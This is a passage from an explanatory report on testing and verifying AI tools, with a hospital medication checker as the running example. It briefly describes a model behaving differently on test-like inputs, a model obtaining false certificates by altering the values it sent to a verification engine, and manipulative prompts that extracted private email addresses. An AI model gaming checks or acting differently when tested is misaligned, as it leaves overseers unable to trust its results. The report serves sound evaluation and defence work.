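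Suppose a company tolerates failures in 2.5% of outputs. People grade 2,000 outputs and find 20 failures, and the judge has the same 90% and 2% rates as before. If the model failed at the tolerated rate, the judge would flag 4.2% of outputs. With 10,000 outputs in the large sample, the margin is about 0.7 percentage points, which lowers the threshold to 3.5%. The judge flags 3%, which is below the threshold, so the model passes. If people had graded only 200 outputs and found the same rates, the threshold would have been about 2.4% and the model would have failed.

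But the judge wasn't needed here, because 20 failures in 2,000 outputs already give an upper bound of just under 1.5% on the failure rate. Feng and colleagues derive a condition for when a judge makes the test more likely to accept a good model. If the model fails 1.1% of the time and the judge catches 90% of failures, the judge's false-alarm rate must be below about 0.4%.

Feng and colleagues' experiments support the general pattern. They tested small models that classify toxic comments and an older chatbot, Alpaca-7B, using Llama models as judges. Their test kept wrong acceptances at about 5%. It accepted more good models than human grading alone when the judge was accurate, but could accept fewer when the judge was weaker. An existing method, prediction-powered inference, uses the judge's grades to reduce the uncertainty of the human ones, and it usually accepted more good models than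 their test did. Feng and colleagues tolerate this disadvantage because their method shows whether the judge's misses or its false alarms are the problem.

Feng and colleagues describe the 5% limit as guaranteed, but their theorem adds error terms that disappear only as the samples grow. They acknowledge that the approximation may be less accurate when failures are rare. They also warn that a tester who compares several judges should choose one using separate data.

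For a limit of 1 in 1,000, this judge would be practically useless. People would have to grade about 68,000 good outputs before even a flawless model had a 50% chance of passing, compared with 2,995 outputs if they did all the grading themselves. The judge is more useful if people check everything it flags, which removes the false alarms. The assessor still has to estimate how many failures the judge misses, and these are likely to include errors the judge would make too.

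### Certificates for a distribution of prompts

There may be too few real cases for a test, or none with a condition the assessor wants to examine. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a programming language for generating test cases. The assessor lists the elements of a situation and how they can combine, and gives each option a probability. The program draws a combination at random, turns it into a prompt and sends it to the model, and a separate checker marks the answer. After many independent draws, the program calculates a confidence interval, which the paper calls a certificate, for the share of correct answers.

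Chaudhary and colleagues tested two vision-language models, Llava-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, on simulated driving scenes. These are their 95% intervals for the share of correct answers:

| Question | Model | Clear weather | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a right turn possible? | Llava | 89–96% | 50–62% |
| Is a right turn possible? | Qwen | 78–88% | 3–10% |
| Is it necessary to stop here? | Llava | 19–30% | 58–71% |
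| Is it necessary to stop here? | Qwen | 49–61% | 79–90% |

The paper gives 200 samples for each test, although Qwen's reported accuracy of 83.2% on right turns in clear weather isn't possible with exactly 200. Whatever the exact number, the drop from about 83% to 6% in rain is far too large to be chance.

Chaudhary and colleagues call this drop a critical safety risk. However, the right turn was always possible, so every error was a wrong "no". Wrongly refusing to turn may block traffic, but a car that ignores a barrier can kill someone. In one scene, Llava said the road was clear when there was a barrier ahead. Both models scored higher in rain on the question about stopping, perhaps because they said "stop" more often, but we can't tell from the score because it combines scenes with and without a barrier. A hospital that used the method should calculate separate intervals for missed dangerous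 orders and false alarms.

The result also depends on which of a model's possible answers count. In another experiment, Chaudhary and colleagues gave models manipulative instructions followed by text from real emails, and checked whether the models revealed a private address. When they took one answer per prompt, Qwen3-4B kept the address private 94% to 99% of the time. But a program that calculates bounds over all the answers the model could give put the probability that it would do so at 52% to 76% on average. A model that usually gives a safe answer can still have a substantial chance of giving an unsafe one if its settings allow less likely tokens.

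A certificate applies only to the distribution the tester wrote. The driving intervals cover simulated scenes with one wording for each question. They also assume the checker is always right, since the method doesn't correct for the checker's errors. Sample size matters as much as in any other test. If the hospital generated 200 dangerous orders and the tool caught them all, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate would be 1.5%, 15 times the limit.

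### Combining results from different kinds of task

The hospital will have many test results for some wards and few for others. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues propose a hierarchical imprecise-probability method for combining such results.

The tester sorts tasks into broad domains, such as coding and reading, and divides each domain into related groups. The method assumes that groups in the same domain tend to have similar success rates, so results from one group influence the estimates for the others in that domain. It treats the domains as independent of each other. The tester then weights the group estimates by the operational profile to get a rate for each domain and for the whole system.

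"Imprecise" means the tester gives a range of priors instead of one. Suppose a tool passes 7 of 10 tests. If the prior counts as one earlier success and three earlier failures, the estimated success rate is 57% (8 ÷ 14). If it counts as three successes and one failure, the estimate is 71% (10 ÷ 14). The method reports the whole range of estimates. After 700 passes in 1,000 tests, the same priors would give 69.8% and 70.0%, so the choice of prior would hardly matter.

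Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues applied the method to four models, using two sets of coding problems and two of reading questions. For the whole mix of tasks, the estimated chance of success on the next task was about 80% to 87%, but the chance of avoiding any failure fell quickly as the number of tasks grew. For example, a model with an 87% chance of success on each task has only about a 25% chance of completing all of ten independent tasks.

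They also ran a simulation in which the true success rate was 58.6%. With small samples and the wrong operational profile, the method's central estimates ranged from 57.1% to 57.5%. With the right profile, they ranged from 57.4% to 58.2%. Simpler methods came about as close, and differences this small could be chance. The range has the advantage of showing how much the answer depends on the prior.

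Combining results from different wards can hide a high miss rate in one of them. Suppose a ward that uses many abbreviations has one miss in 200 dangerous orders, or 5 in 1,000. If the assessor counts the results from other wards as 500 more orders with a miss rate of 1 in 2,000, the estimate for this ward falls to 1.8 in 1,000. The lower estimate is sensible if the wards are alike, but misleading if the abbreviations cause the misses. The assessor should look for such differences before combining the results.

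The method also assumes that the tasks are independent, for example because every order starts a new session. If the tool keeps information from earlier orders, one misreading could affect several later ones.

### What invalidates a test

All of these calculations can be correct and still give the wrong answer if the test cases or the marking are at fault.

A common mistake is to count related cases as independent. Suppose the assessor photographs 300 labels about ten times each to get 2,995 cases. If the tool handles all the photographs of a label alike, there are really only 300 cases, and a perfect result supports a limit of about 1 in 100. If the results for each label have a correlation of 0.5, a standard correction gives the equivalent of about 545 cases:

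2,995 / (1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5) = 545

The simplest remedy is to use one photograph per label. If a label has several photographs, the assessor can treat them as a single group when calculating the uncertainty. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues describe a report for Anthropic in which Miller recommends the same kind of correction for related benchmark questions.

A model may also have seen the test items in training. If it has memorised the answers to half of the test orders and misses 1 in 250 of the others, the test will show a miss rate of 1 in 500. Repeated testing can also understate the miss rate, even when the test is private. Suppose a supplier tries 20 versions of a tool that each miss exactly 1 in 1,000 dangerous orders, with a fresh test of 2,995 orders each time. The chance that at least one version passes is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). Reusing the same orders is worse, because the supplier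 can also adjust the tool to suit them. The assessor should therefore keep the final test secret, use it once, and ask how many versions failed earlier tests.

Answer keys can be wrong too. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems graded by automated tests (The Decoder, *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*). OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed, about 28% of the set, and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Some of the problems had also appeared in models' training data. Faulty tests lower scores and exposure in training raises them, so nobody can tell from a score alone how well a model writes code.

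For a limit of 1 in 1,000, the answer key's own error rate has to be much lower than the limit. If the key is wrong on about 1 in 500 test orders, a perfect tool will appear to make about six errors in 2,995 orders and will fail. Checking only the apparent errors would clear that tool, but it would miss any orders that a tool and the key both got wrong. Two pharmacists should mark the orders separately before the tool is run on them, and a third should settle any differences.

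Test inputs may also differ from the inputs the model receives in use. A sample that represents the wards in March can be out of date by June if the hospital has switched to a paracetamol manufacturer that uses a different label. The bound on the failure rate still holds for the old labels, but the assessor needs a new sample to cover the new ones.

Finally, a model may respond differently to inputs that look like a test, for example because they contain invented patient names, perfect spelling or a long run of dangerous orders. Even without any intent to deceive, it might check test-like questions more carefully than ordinary orders if its training included many such questions and rewarded careful checking. The assessor can look for this by presenting the same few hundred difficult orders in both the test's format and the ward's, and comparing the errors. Dangerous orders should also be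 mixed with ordinary ones at roughly the ward's rate of 1 in 200. This brings back some of the extra work of random sampling, but the added safe orders can come straight from the hospital's records, and nobody has to mark them for the test of dangerous misses.

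## Proving properties of outputs and networks

Sampling can show that the tool rarely misses a dangerous order, but it can't rule out a miss on the next one. A proof can rule out some errors if we can define the inputs and the required property exactly. For example, "the paracetamol in this order adds up to at most 4,000 mg" is precise enough to prove, but "the tool reads labels correctly" isn't, because no formula defines which photographs show a 500 mg tablet.

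A supplier who calls a system "proven" or "certified" could mean a proof about any of these:

| Object of the proof | Example | Method |
|---|---|---|
| One output | This order's total dose is within the limit | Ordinary code, a solver or a proof checker |
| The network's response to a range of inputs | No tiny change to the pixels of this photograph alters the reading | Bound propagation or randomized smoothing |
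| An average error rate | At most one explanation in ten contains a false statement | Conformal prediction |

Proving one of these properties does little to establish the others. The hospital can prove that today's order is within the limit without learning whether tomorrow's will be. It can also prove that a network gives the same reading for every slightly altered copy of a photograph, even if that reading is wrong.

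### Checking an order with code or a solver

Suppose a doctor orders two 500 mg paracetamol tablets three times a day, plus two tablets of co-codamol twice a day, each of which also contains 500 mg of paracetamol. A program can check the order against this constraint:

total = Σ (tablets × mg of paracetamol per tablet × times a day) ≤ 4,000

The total is 2 × 500 × 3 + 2 × 500 × 2 = 5,000 mg, so the program blocks the order. It adds the doses the same way every time, whereas the language model might compare each dose with the limit separately or multiply the doses.

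The hospital may also want to know whether a rule is safe for every order that follows it. For this it can use a solver, a program that either finds values that meet a set of conditions or proves that there are none. Suppose a ward's rule is that no single product may supply more than 4,000 mg. The assessor asks the solver for two doses, a and b, that follow the rule but break the limit:

a ≤ 4,000, b ≤ 4,000, a + b > 4,000

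The solver might return a = 3,000 and b = 2,000, which shows that an order can follow the rule and still exceed the limit. If the ward lowers the maximum to 2,000 mg per product, the conditions have no solution, which proves that no order for two products can follow the rule and exceed the limit. The proof doesn't cover orders for three products.

A language model can translate a written policy into constraints for a solver, which reasons about them reliably, but the translation may be wrong. For example, if the policy allows 4 g "in 24 hours" and the constraint instead allows 4 g per calendar day, a patient could take four 1 g doses between noon and 11 p.m. on Monday and another at 4 a.m. on Tuesday. Both days are within the constraint's limit, but the patient has taken 5 g in 16 hours.

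### Proof checkers

Longer arguments need a proof checker. The best known is Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A small core program checks that each step follows by fixed rules from definitions, axioms or earlier results. Unlike an LLM judge's verdict, the result does not depend on how convincing the argument sounds.

Automatic proof checking makes it possible to use an unreliable model to find proofs. *Advancing Mathematics Research* (2026) describes a system that does this, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus. A language model drafts a proof, Lean checks whether it compiles, and the model uses the error messages to write the next draft. Lean lets an author mark an unfinished step with the word "sorry", so the system stops only when it has a proof with no such steps. The model's mistakes waste time but don't make the final proof less reliable.

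OpenAI has produced the largest recent test of this approach. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, it published ten results in August 2026, each with a Lean proof. On 6 October it released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, and the next day it withdrew three of them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others used. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 more.

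Only about 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the proofs to be right or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and he is concerned about those that weren't formalized (Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026)). The share with a Lean proof may differ by field. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty number theory manuscripts and found seven relevant and only one formally verified (Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026)).

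### When the formal statement isn't what anyone meant

Even a complete Lean proof establishes only the statement written in Lean. Four days after the October release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer noted in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

The mismatch can be hard to see. In Lean's standard mathematics library, for example, dividing a number by zero gives zero. This convention is harmless if everyone remembers it. But suppose a hospital formalizes a limit on the daily dose per kilogram of body weight, and it records a weight of 0 for patients nobody has weighed. For these patients, a daily dose of 4,000 mg comes out as 0 mg per kilogram, which is within any limit. Lean would accept a valid proof that the dose is allowed.

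The formal proof may also differ from the argument that people read. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a faulty proof of a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the expression equals 1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the formal proof even though the written one was still wrong.

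Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's best-known result, a proof announced in September that solutions to the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time. At one point, the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives of another function, while the Lean version needs five and so proves a weaker bound. Elsewhere, the Lean code reaches a different bound by a different argument. The researchers do not claim that the written proof is wrong, and Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

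The paper also argues that faithful translation is, in general, harder than the halting problem (deciding whether a given program will ever stop), which no computer can solve for all programs. This rules out a method that always works, but a person can still check an individual translation, and a constraint on paracetamol is much easier to check than a proof about fluids.

The hospital's checks and the tool's explanations could disagree in the same way. Suppose the tool multiplies the doses, the program adds them, and both block the order. The pharmacist then sees a decision that has been proven correct, but with an invalid explanation. The hospital should show her the program's calculation instead of the tool's explanation.

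### Letting the engine derive the value

A correct checker can still certify the wrong thing if the model chooses what it checks. *Structural Certification for Reliable Physical Design with Language Models* (Vyas and Stoev, 2026) tested this in five fields, including drone design and drug formulation. A language model proposed a design, and an engine (ordinary code that implements published equations) decided whether it met the goal. If the design failed, the engine reported which law the design broke and by how much, and the model tried again. The loop could end with a certificate, a finding that the goal was impossible, or no decision.

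For one impossible goal, the model had to verify that two black holes with fixed masses of 36 and 29 suns had a chirp mass of 50 suns. Chirp mass is a combination of the two masses that shapes the gravitational waves they emit, and for this pair it is 28.1 suns. In one version of the test, the model sent the engine both the masses and the claimed chirp mass. It could then pass by changing the masses to a pair whose chirp mass was 50 suns, and the engine would certify a calculation that was correct but described different black holes from those in the goal.

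In the other version, the engine read the masses from the goal and derived the chirp mass itself, so the model could change neither. On the black-hole goals, the model obtained a false certificate in 19 of 45 trials when it supplied the values and in none of 45 when the engine derived them. The results across all five fields were less dramatic:

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
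| Possible goals met without the engine | 26 of 50 | 26 of 50 |
| Possible goals met with the engine | 44 of 50 | 33 of 50 |
| False certificates on impossible goals, model supplies the value | 2 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| False certificates on impossible goals, engine derives the value | 0 of 25 | 0 of 25 |

Llama's lower completion rate came almost entirely from stalling. It read the engine's correction and described the right value in words, but did not submit it. A much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, stalled on all 25 impossible goals, so it produced neither false certificates nor useful answers. A weaker model therefore made the system less useful without making its certificates less reliable.

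Vyas and Stoev count no false certificates across 80 trials in which the model had to use the derived value. A sample of that size would only put an upper bound of about 3.7% on the rate of false certificates, and even that is optimistic because many trials repeated the same few goals. The system's design is a stronger argument against false certificates, because the model can't falsify a number it isn't allowed to write. The trials only check that the code follows the design. The researchers wrote all the goals, and both work for the company that funded the study. They acknowledge that a certificate is only as reliable as the engine's equations.

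For the medication tool, the program should take the tablets and times from the prescribing system and use the barcode on the box to look up the strength in a product database. If the tool instead reads the strength from the label itself, it has the same problem as the model that chose its own masses. The hospital may not need a language model for this step at all. In the study, a short program without one met all 14 targets in the two fields where a simple formula gave the answer.

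Code and proof checkers remove several reasoning errors that models share with people, such as being swayed by the order of the medicines or by how believable the result is. But they don't correct their inputs. If the tool turns "six times a day" into "every six hours", the program will calculate the wrong dose even though its arithmetic is right. If the tool picks the dose limit by the ward instead of the patient's age, the proof will be valid but will use the wrong limit.

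### Bound propagation through a network

To prove something about the reading of the label itself, engineers have to analyse the network. They choose a range of inputs, such as every photograph whose pixels differ from the original by at most a set amount, and calculate limits on the network's output that hold for the whole range.

Consider a tiny network that reads two brightness values, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.2. A positive output means "500 mg" and a negative one means "50 mg". It has two neurons, each of which replaces a negative result with zero:

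A = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

B = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

output = A − B − 0.1

For the original values, A is 0.8, B is 0.4 and the output is 0.3, so the network reads "500 mg". Now let each brightness value change by up to 0.1:

| | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| x₂ | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| A | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Output | 0.6 − 0.6 − 0.1 = −0.1 | 1.0 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.7 |

The lower limit is negative, so this calculation can't rule out a reading of "50 mg". But the limit is too low, because it combines the lowest value of A, which requires x₁ to be 0.5, with the highest value of B, which requires x₁ to be 0.7. A better method tracks how each neuron depends on the inputs. Both sums stay positive throughout the range, so the output is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) − 0.1, or 2x₂ − 0.1. That lies between 0.1 and 0.5, which proves that the reading stays "500 mg" for every change in the range.

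The calculation gets harder if a neuron's sum can be either negative or positive. Suppose a sum z lies between −1 and 3. The verifier replaces the neuron's response, which bends at zero, with straight lines above and below it. The upper line is 0.75(z + 1), which gives 0.75 at z = 0, where the neuron really outputs 0. These gaps add up from layer to layer. If the final limits are too loose, the verifier can split the problem into one case where z is negative and one where it is positive, and solve each exactly. With 30 such neurons, there could be 2³⁰ cases, over a billion.

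Transformers are also hard to verify because attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input and softmax uses exponentials, and straight lines approximate both poorly. Researchers compare their verifiers in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, which α,β-CROWN won every year from 2021 to 2024. The vision transformers among the 2023 test problems had fewer than 100,000 parameters. ViT-22B, one of the models compared with people, has more than 200,000 times as many. An assessor shouldn't expect this kind of proof for a commercial vision-language model, although a supplier might be able to provide one for a small separate network that only reads the strength.

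Proving that a network is stable under small pixel changes rules out a kind of failure with no close human equivalent, in which a change too small for a person to notice alters the answer. The proof does not rule out errors the network makes on the original photograph. For example, a network can be provably stable and still recognise paracetamol by the colour of the box.

### Randomized smoothing

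Randomized smoothing gives a weaker guarantee but works with networks of any size, because it needs only their answers. The tester makes many copies of a photograph, adds random noise to every pixel, runs the classifier on each copy and takes the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that this majority label can't change as long as the change to the photograph is smaller than:

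radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is the probability of the top label on a noisy copy, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. If pixel values run from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright), then with σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99 the radius is 0.5 × 2.326 = 1.16.

The tester has to estimate p by sampling. If 299 noisy copies all get the same label, p is at least 0.99 with 95% confidence, by the same calculation that gave 2,995 dangerous orders for a limit of 1 in 1,000. Each photograph's certificate therefore has a small chance of being wrong, and the classifier has to run hundreds or thousands of times to produce it.

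A radius of 1.16 also covers only small changes to a picture. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If every value changes by the same amount, the radius allows about 0.003 each, which is less than one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale. Turning one black pixel white changes three colour values from 0 to 1. This change has a size of √3, or about 1.73, which is outside the guarantee. A shadow that darkens the whole label by 5% has a size of about 19 and is also outside it.

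Noise makes pictures harder to classify, so smoothing usually lowers accuracy somewhat. In the 2019 study, the smoothed network gave the right label, with a certificate for a radius of 0.5, on 49% of ImageNet test pictures. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, raised this to 71%. They used another model to remove the noise before a vision transformer of about 300 million parameters classified the picture. Bound propagation cannot yet verify transformers anywhere near that size.

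Most of the remaining errors are the ones found in the comparisons with people. The certificate doesn't apply to creases, odd angles or strong blur, because those changes are much larger than the radius. It also doesn't show that the majority label is correct. For a tool that writes free text, the tester must first reduce its answers to a fixed list, such as the possible tablet strengths, so that a majority can be counted.

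### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets a threshold from past cases so that the average error rate on new ones stays below a chosen level. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) uses it to remove doubtful claims from a model's answers.

The hospital could apply it to the tool's explanations. Pharmacists take 99 past explanations, called the calibration set, and mark each statement true or false. For each explanation, they record the highest confidence the tool gave to any false statement, or zero if everything was true. To have at least 90% of new explanations free of false statements, they sort the 99 numbers and take the one in position:

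k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ = ⌈100 × 0.9⌉ = 90

Here n is the number of explanations in the calibration set, α is the tolerated error rate, and the brackets mean rounding up. If the 90th number is 0.83, the tool deletes every statement with a confidence of 0.83 or less. The guarantee holds because, if a new explanation comes from the same source as the other 99, its number is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. That number therefore has at least a 90% chance of being 0.83 or lower, in which case the tool deletes all of the explanation's false statements.

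This works even if the tool's confidence is badly calibrated, but poor confidence scores cause the tool to delete many true statements too. A tool that deleted everything would also meet the guarantee. Mohri and Hashimoto report guarantees of 80% to 90% while keeping most of the original output.

Deleting statements one at a time can break an argument. Suppose the tool states that one product supplies 3 g and another 2 g, so the order exceeds the 4 g limit. If it deletes the statement about the 2 g, the conclusion no longer follows. In *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025) first map which steps depend on which, then keep a claim only if they also keep the steps that support it. On mathematical problems, they reached 90% correctness by this stricter standard while keeping at least 80% of the claims. The method directly addresses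 errors of logic, which checking facts alone doesn't reveal, but someone still has to judge whether each step follows in every explanation in the calibration set.

The guarantee covers the average error rate over cases like those in the calibration set. Suppose doctors write 90% of orders in full and abbreviate the rest. If false statements remain in 6% of explanations for the full orders and 46% for the abbreviated ones, the average is 10% and the guarantee holds. Empty explanations also count as free of errors. If the tool deletes everything in half of its explanations, an overall rate of 10% means that one in five of the explanations left for a pharmacist to read contains a false statement. The guarantee, like the certificates for a distribution of prompts, no longer holds when the inputs change.

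For the hospital's limit of 1 in 1,000, the formula requires at least 999 dangerous orders as calibration cases. This is fewer than the 2,995 in the sampling test, but the guarantee also averages over all the calibration sets the hospital might have drawn. With any particular set of 999, there is up to a 37% chance (0.999⁹⁹⁹) that the true rate is above the limit. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 2,995 orders, as in the sampling test.

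Conformal prediction also does not control where the remaining errors occur. They may be on orders that people find easy, and the tool will have had high confidence in them, so the pharmacist gets little warning. The method does not distinguish a wrong manufacturer from a tenfold overdose unless the hospital counts only dangerous statements as errors when it marks the calibration set.

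## Choosing reviewers and backup models whose errors differ

Some of the tool's errors will get past every test and proof, so the hospital needs a checker to catch them. The checker could be a pharmacist, another language model or the same model asked again. It has to be right on the orders that the tool gets wrong, so a good general record isn't enough.

### How shared errors weaken a second check

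Suppose the tool and its checker each err on 5% of cases. If their errors are independent, both fail on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of cases. If they share more errors than chance would produce, their errors are correlated, and the rate is higher:

both fail = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors, which equals error consistency when p₁ = p₂.

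| Error correlation | Both fail | Share of the tool's errors that the checker also gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 5% |
| 0.41 | 2.2% | 44% |
| 0.60 | 3.1% | 62% |

The values 0.41 and 0.60 come from an October 2026 study in which people and models each got more than a third of the items wrong. Nobody has shown that the same correlations would hold at an error rate of 5%, so the table is only an illustration.

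Two checkers can share errors without influencing each other. If each errs on 1% of easy orders and 41% of hard ones, and one order in ten is hard, each errs on 5% of orders overall. Even if their errors on any given order are independent, they would fail together on 1.7% of orders (0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41²), because both do badly on the hard ones.

Software engineers found in the 1980s that programs written by separate teams can fail on the same inputs, which limits how much reliability a critical program gains from a majority vote among several versions. John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program from the same specification, and the researchers ran each version on a million inputs. The versions were individually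 very reliable, but two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, roughly ten times as many as independent failures would have produced. Versions failed together because separate programmers had made mistakes in the same difficult parts of the problem, and on some inputs eight versions failed at once.

### People and models on the same items

The October 2026 study is Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They collected 3,957 questions on tasks such as spotting deception, checking facts and judging whether a plan of action was unsafe. They paid 416 people, recruited online, to answer them, and took the most common answer of three people as the human answer. People were right on 62.5% of the questions and a version of Claude Sonnet on 65.3%, but often on different ones:

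| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

Someone who could always tell which of the two was right would have scored 78.0%, almost 13 points more than the model alone. But the errors overlapped on 22% of questions, far more than the 13% or so expected from independent errors at the same rates.

A person and a model still shared fewer errors than two models did. The correlation was 0.41 between people and a model, and 0.60 between Claude Sonnet and Gemini. Choosing perfectly between a human answer and a model's would have given the right answer on 78% to 79% of the test questions, compared with 75% for choosing perfectly between the two models' answers.

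However, nobody knows in advance whether to choose the person's answer or the model's. Shi and colleagues tried rules that compared the confidence of people and models, in 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and other settings. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination with hindsight, the result was on average 0.3 points worse than always using whichever of the two was better overall.

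The study is only a rough guide for the hospital. Its raters were not specialists, and they voted in groups of three, which is usually more accurate than relying on one person. The researchers also left out tasks on which an initial test model scored 70% or more, because they needed enough errors to compare. The tool and the pharmacist will both be right far more than 70% of the time, and their few errors may overlap more or less than the errors in the study did.

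### Other models as backups

The same pattern of shared errors appears across hundreds of models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The rate was 60% across 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions, compared with 33% if the models had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Across 349 models on another set, it was 42%, compared with 13%.

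Models from the same company agreed more, as did models with the same underlying design. Even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and design, more accurate models shared more errors. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong. As with the vision networks, a backup from another supplier may therefore share the first model's errors.

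Shared errors also distort grading. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's, the judge counted a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. Judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from their own company. A judge may miss more errors in one model than in another, so any correction for its errors has to be based on human grades of the model being tested.

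A vote among many models can fail for the same reason. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4%.

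The weaker models in the group don't explain this result. The 15 models averaged about 75% accuracy, and a majority vote of 15 independent models with that accuracy would be right about 98% of the time. However, the 87% may somewhat overstate agreement. If it includes questions that only one model missed, those count as perfect agreement. Some of the hardest questions were also faulty or unfair. One answer option read "thirty percent (10%)", and a few questions referred to a document the models didn't have.

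Another way to express the loss is to calculate how many independent judges a group is worth. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, then:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) used five small open models, each with two sets of instructions, as ten judges that picked the better of two answers. The average correlation between their errors was 0.21, so the judges' average error had as much chance variation as that of 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) = 3.5 independent judges. The same correction applies to ten photographs of one label. Hossain and colleagues warn that the result doesn't mean 3.5 judges could replace the ten.

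They also tested three leading models from different companies: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Among the six leading models in the study, pairs from different companies shared about as many errors as two versions of Gemini did.

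A leading model and a small open one shared very few errors, with a correlation of only 0.07, but that doesn't make the small model a good backup. At the average accuracies in the study, the leading models erred 11% of the time and the small ones 34%. The formula for two checkers then gives:

| Backup for a leading model | Both wrong | The two disagree |
|---|---|---|
| A leading model from another company | 5.3% | 11% |
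| A small open model | 4.8% | 35% |

The small model would reduce shared errors by half a percentage point, but someone would have to settle three times as many disagreements. A low correlation is useful only if the backup is also accurate enough. Using both kinds of judge instead of only the six leading models doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But on the same questions, a majority vote of the mixed group was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

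A model with a very different design may still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language models with Jev, a classifier that outputs a probability for each permitted grade and writes no text. The language models repeated 96% of the errors that Jev made with the most confidence. If the errors had been independent, about 50% would have matched.

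They then simulated a system in which Jev graded everything and passed its least confident grades to a language model. With the cheaper language models as backups, the system was at most 2.7 points more accurate than the best single judge, even when they chose the confidence threshold by looking at the answers. Some of the shared errors may be disagreements about how to grade. On most sets of graded scales, Jev and the language models gave lower grades than the human raters, perhaps because the raters followed unwritten conventions.

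### Asking the same model again

Asking a model the same question twice is cheaper than buying a second model, but it doesn't help if the model repeats its errors. Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *From Seeing to Reporting*, tested this with 260 screenshots. A vision-language model received an instruction such as "only allow values from a list" and had to return the point where a user should click. They compared each answer with another and raised an alarm if the two points were more than 1.5% of the screen's longer side apart.

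| Model under test | Errors caught by a second call to the same model | Errors caught by a different model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 17% (4 of 23) | 61% (14 of 23) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 36% | 71% |

In both cases, the different model was Gemini 3.8 Flash. It missed 27% of the targets, three times as many as GPT-6.1, but caught more of GPT-6.1's errors than a second call to GPT-6.1 did. When GPT-6.1 was wrong, the second call landed near the same wrong point 83% of the time.

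Gemini's advantage came partly from flagging more answers: about 37 of GPT-6.1's 260, compared with about 11 for the second call. When the researchers adjusted the threshold so that both methods flagged about 18 answers, Gemini caught nine errors and the second call caught six. The gap also narrowed when each model zoomed in on the area it had chosen and gave a more exact point. A second call then caught 50% of GPT-6.1's remaining errors, and Gemini caught 70%. These percentages are rough because there were only about 20 errors to catch.

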